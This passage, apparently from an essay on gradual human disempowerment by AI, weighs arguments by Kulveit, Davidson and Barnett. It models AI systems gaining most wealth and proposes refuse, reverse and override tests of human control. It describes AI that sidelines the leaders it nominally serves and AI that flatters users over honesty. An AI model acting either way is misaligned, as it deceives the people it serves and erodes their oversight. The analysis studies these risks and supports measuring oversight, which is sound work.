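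Kulveit answers that "aligned" can mean different things. An AI might do what its developer wants and still serve an institution instead of the person who nominally runs it. A government's AI would then work for the state, and presidents and ministers would mostly approve what it proposed. If the AI served the president personally, the country would be close to a dictatorship, and other officials and citizens would fight that. Davidson asks why leaders would not notice their AI sidelining them and change its instructions. Kulveit thinks leaders already serve their organizations more than they control them.

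On culture, Kulveit replies that money does not determine what people want. People with very little money already influence the rich and powerful through social media. Davidson points out that people would own the AI systems that produced the culture. But an owner who wants the largest possible audience may let the AI write whatever attracts people, as some publishers already do with clickbait.

Davidson also tries to make the best case for the opposing view and finds it more convincing than expected. Suppose companies could make AI honest, but customers preferred to be told that their own choices were wise. Companies that sold honest AI would lose customers, and leaders might also choose advisers that flattered them. Nobody would then get a clear warning, even though the technical problem had been solved. The ratings that Sharma and colleagues studied are a small piece of evidence that this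 could happen.

The disagreement may make little difference to most people, because someone with no job, savings or influence would be in a similar position whether a few hundred people held the power or no one did. It matters more for prevention. Wider ownership, taxes and limits on executive power are familiar remedies for rule by a small elite, but they would not be enough if even the elite could lose control.

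### Could a loss of relative power be acceptable?

Both sides of that dispute treat a loss of human power as bad. Davidson questions this where AI is aligned, since people are often selfish and incompetent, and refusing to hand decisions to something better could be a serious mistake. In a comment on a forum post by Kulveit (2025), Matthew Barnett goes further and argues that a peaceful decline in people's relative power need not be bad at all. Barnett gives the example of the European aristocracy, which lost influence during the Industrial Revolution while many aristocrats lived well and most other people became better off. Barnett adds that AI systems might also have interests that count, and that people could trade with them under laws that protected everyone's property. People could then live on what they own without anyone needing their work, as retired people already do.

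The growth model used above for companies shows how people's lives can improve while their share of wealth shrinks. Suppose people own 99 percent of all wealth and AI systems own the rest, and people's wealth grows by 5 percent a year while the AI systems' wealth grows by 10 percent.

| Years | Share of wealth that people own | People's wealth compared with the start |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 99% | Same |
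| 92 | 50% | About 100 times |
| 200 | Less than 0.5% | About 22,000 times |

People in this example would be extremely rich but almost irrelevant. Staying rich would depend on conditions the table leaves out. Land and energy are limited, and AI systems with most of the wealth could bid up their price. Kulveit and colleagues consider this one way people might become unable to afford necessities. People would also need the law to keep protecting them. Barnett points out that every individual is already far weaker than the rest of society and still relies on the law for protection. A critic asks in response whether chimpanzees or dolphins could have made a law that kept humans out of their habitat.

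Barnett's comparison is only partly convincing. An individual is safe partly because the people who make and enforce the law are vulnerable in the same ways and want similar protection. AI systems might not need protection from hunger or illness, so they would have less reason to maintain such laws for their own sake. The aristocrats likewise lost power to other people, who still needed farmland, courts and safe streets. Barnett may be right that a peaceful relative decline can be good, but people would have to secure its terms while they still had the power to insist on them. They would also have to care about more than comfort, because someone who values self-government for its own sake would lose something even with 22,000 times the money.

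### What to measure

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking human influence by measuring how many major corporate decisions AI makes, how much popular culture people create, and how complicated laws have become, since people struggle to challenge laws they can't understand. These figures would show how much people had delegated, but people can delegate a great deal and stay in control, as they do when they hire a good accountant.

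*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines influence as people's practical ability to shape important goals, challenge decisions and change the arrangements that govern AI. People are permanently disempowered only if they have lost this influence and have no realistic way to get it back. Handing over a task for a while is not disempowerment under this definition.

Researchers could therefore ask who can refuse, reverse or override a decision, as well as who holds the title. The tests below are suggestions.

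| Ability | Question | Possible test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refuse | Can a person turn down an AI decision without a heavy penalty? | Offer patients or benefit claimants a human decision, and record how much longer they wait and what they pay |
| Reverse | Can an institution go back to human decisions? | Switch the AI off for a week and measure how much of the work staff can do |
| Override | Can an official change a decision and make the change stick? | Add recommendations with known errors, and count how many the official rejects and how many rejections take effect |

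Approval rates alone would be a misleading measure of human control. An official who accepts 98 of every 100 recommendations may be approving them without scrutiny, or the AI may have been right 98 times. An auditor could help tell these cases apart by adding 20 recommendations with serious errors. An official who rejects 18 of them still has real control, at least if colleagues act on the rejections, but one who rejects only one has very little.

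Switching the AI off would also expose lost skills, though not every lost skill matters. Sharma and colleagues note that sailors who use GPS may forget how to navigate by the stars but can still go where they want. It would matter more if a court's staff could no longer tell whether a ruling followed the law, because they could not judge when to overrule the AI.

Such tests would be most urgent in the armed forces, where competition is strong and mistakes are hard to undo. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that human control could decline so subtly that people would give up their authority before anyone noticed. It suggests following the same systems over time, since a single inspection would not reveal a slow decline. Institutions should run the first tests while they still employ people who did the work before AI, because once those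 people retire, it will be much harder to find out what staff could do without it.
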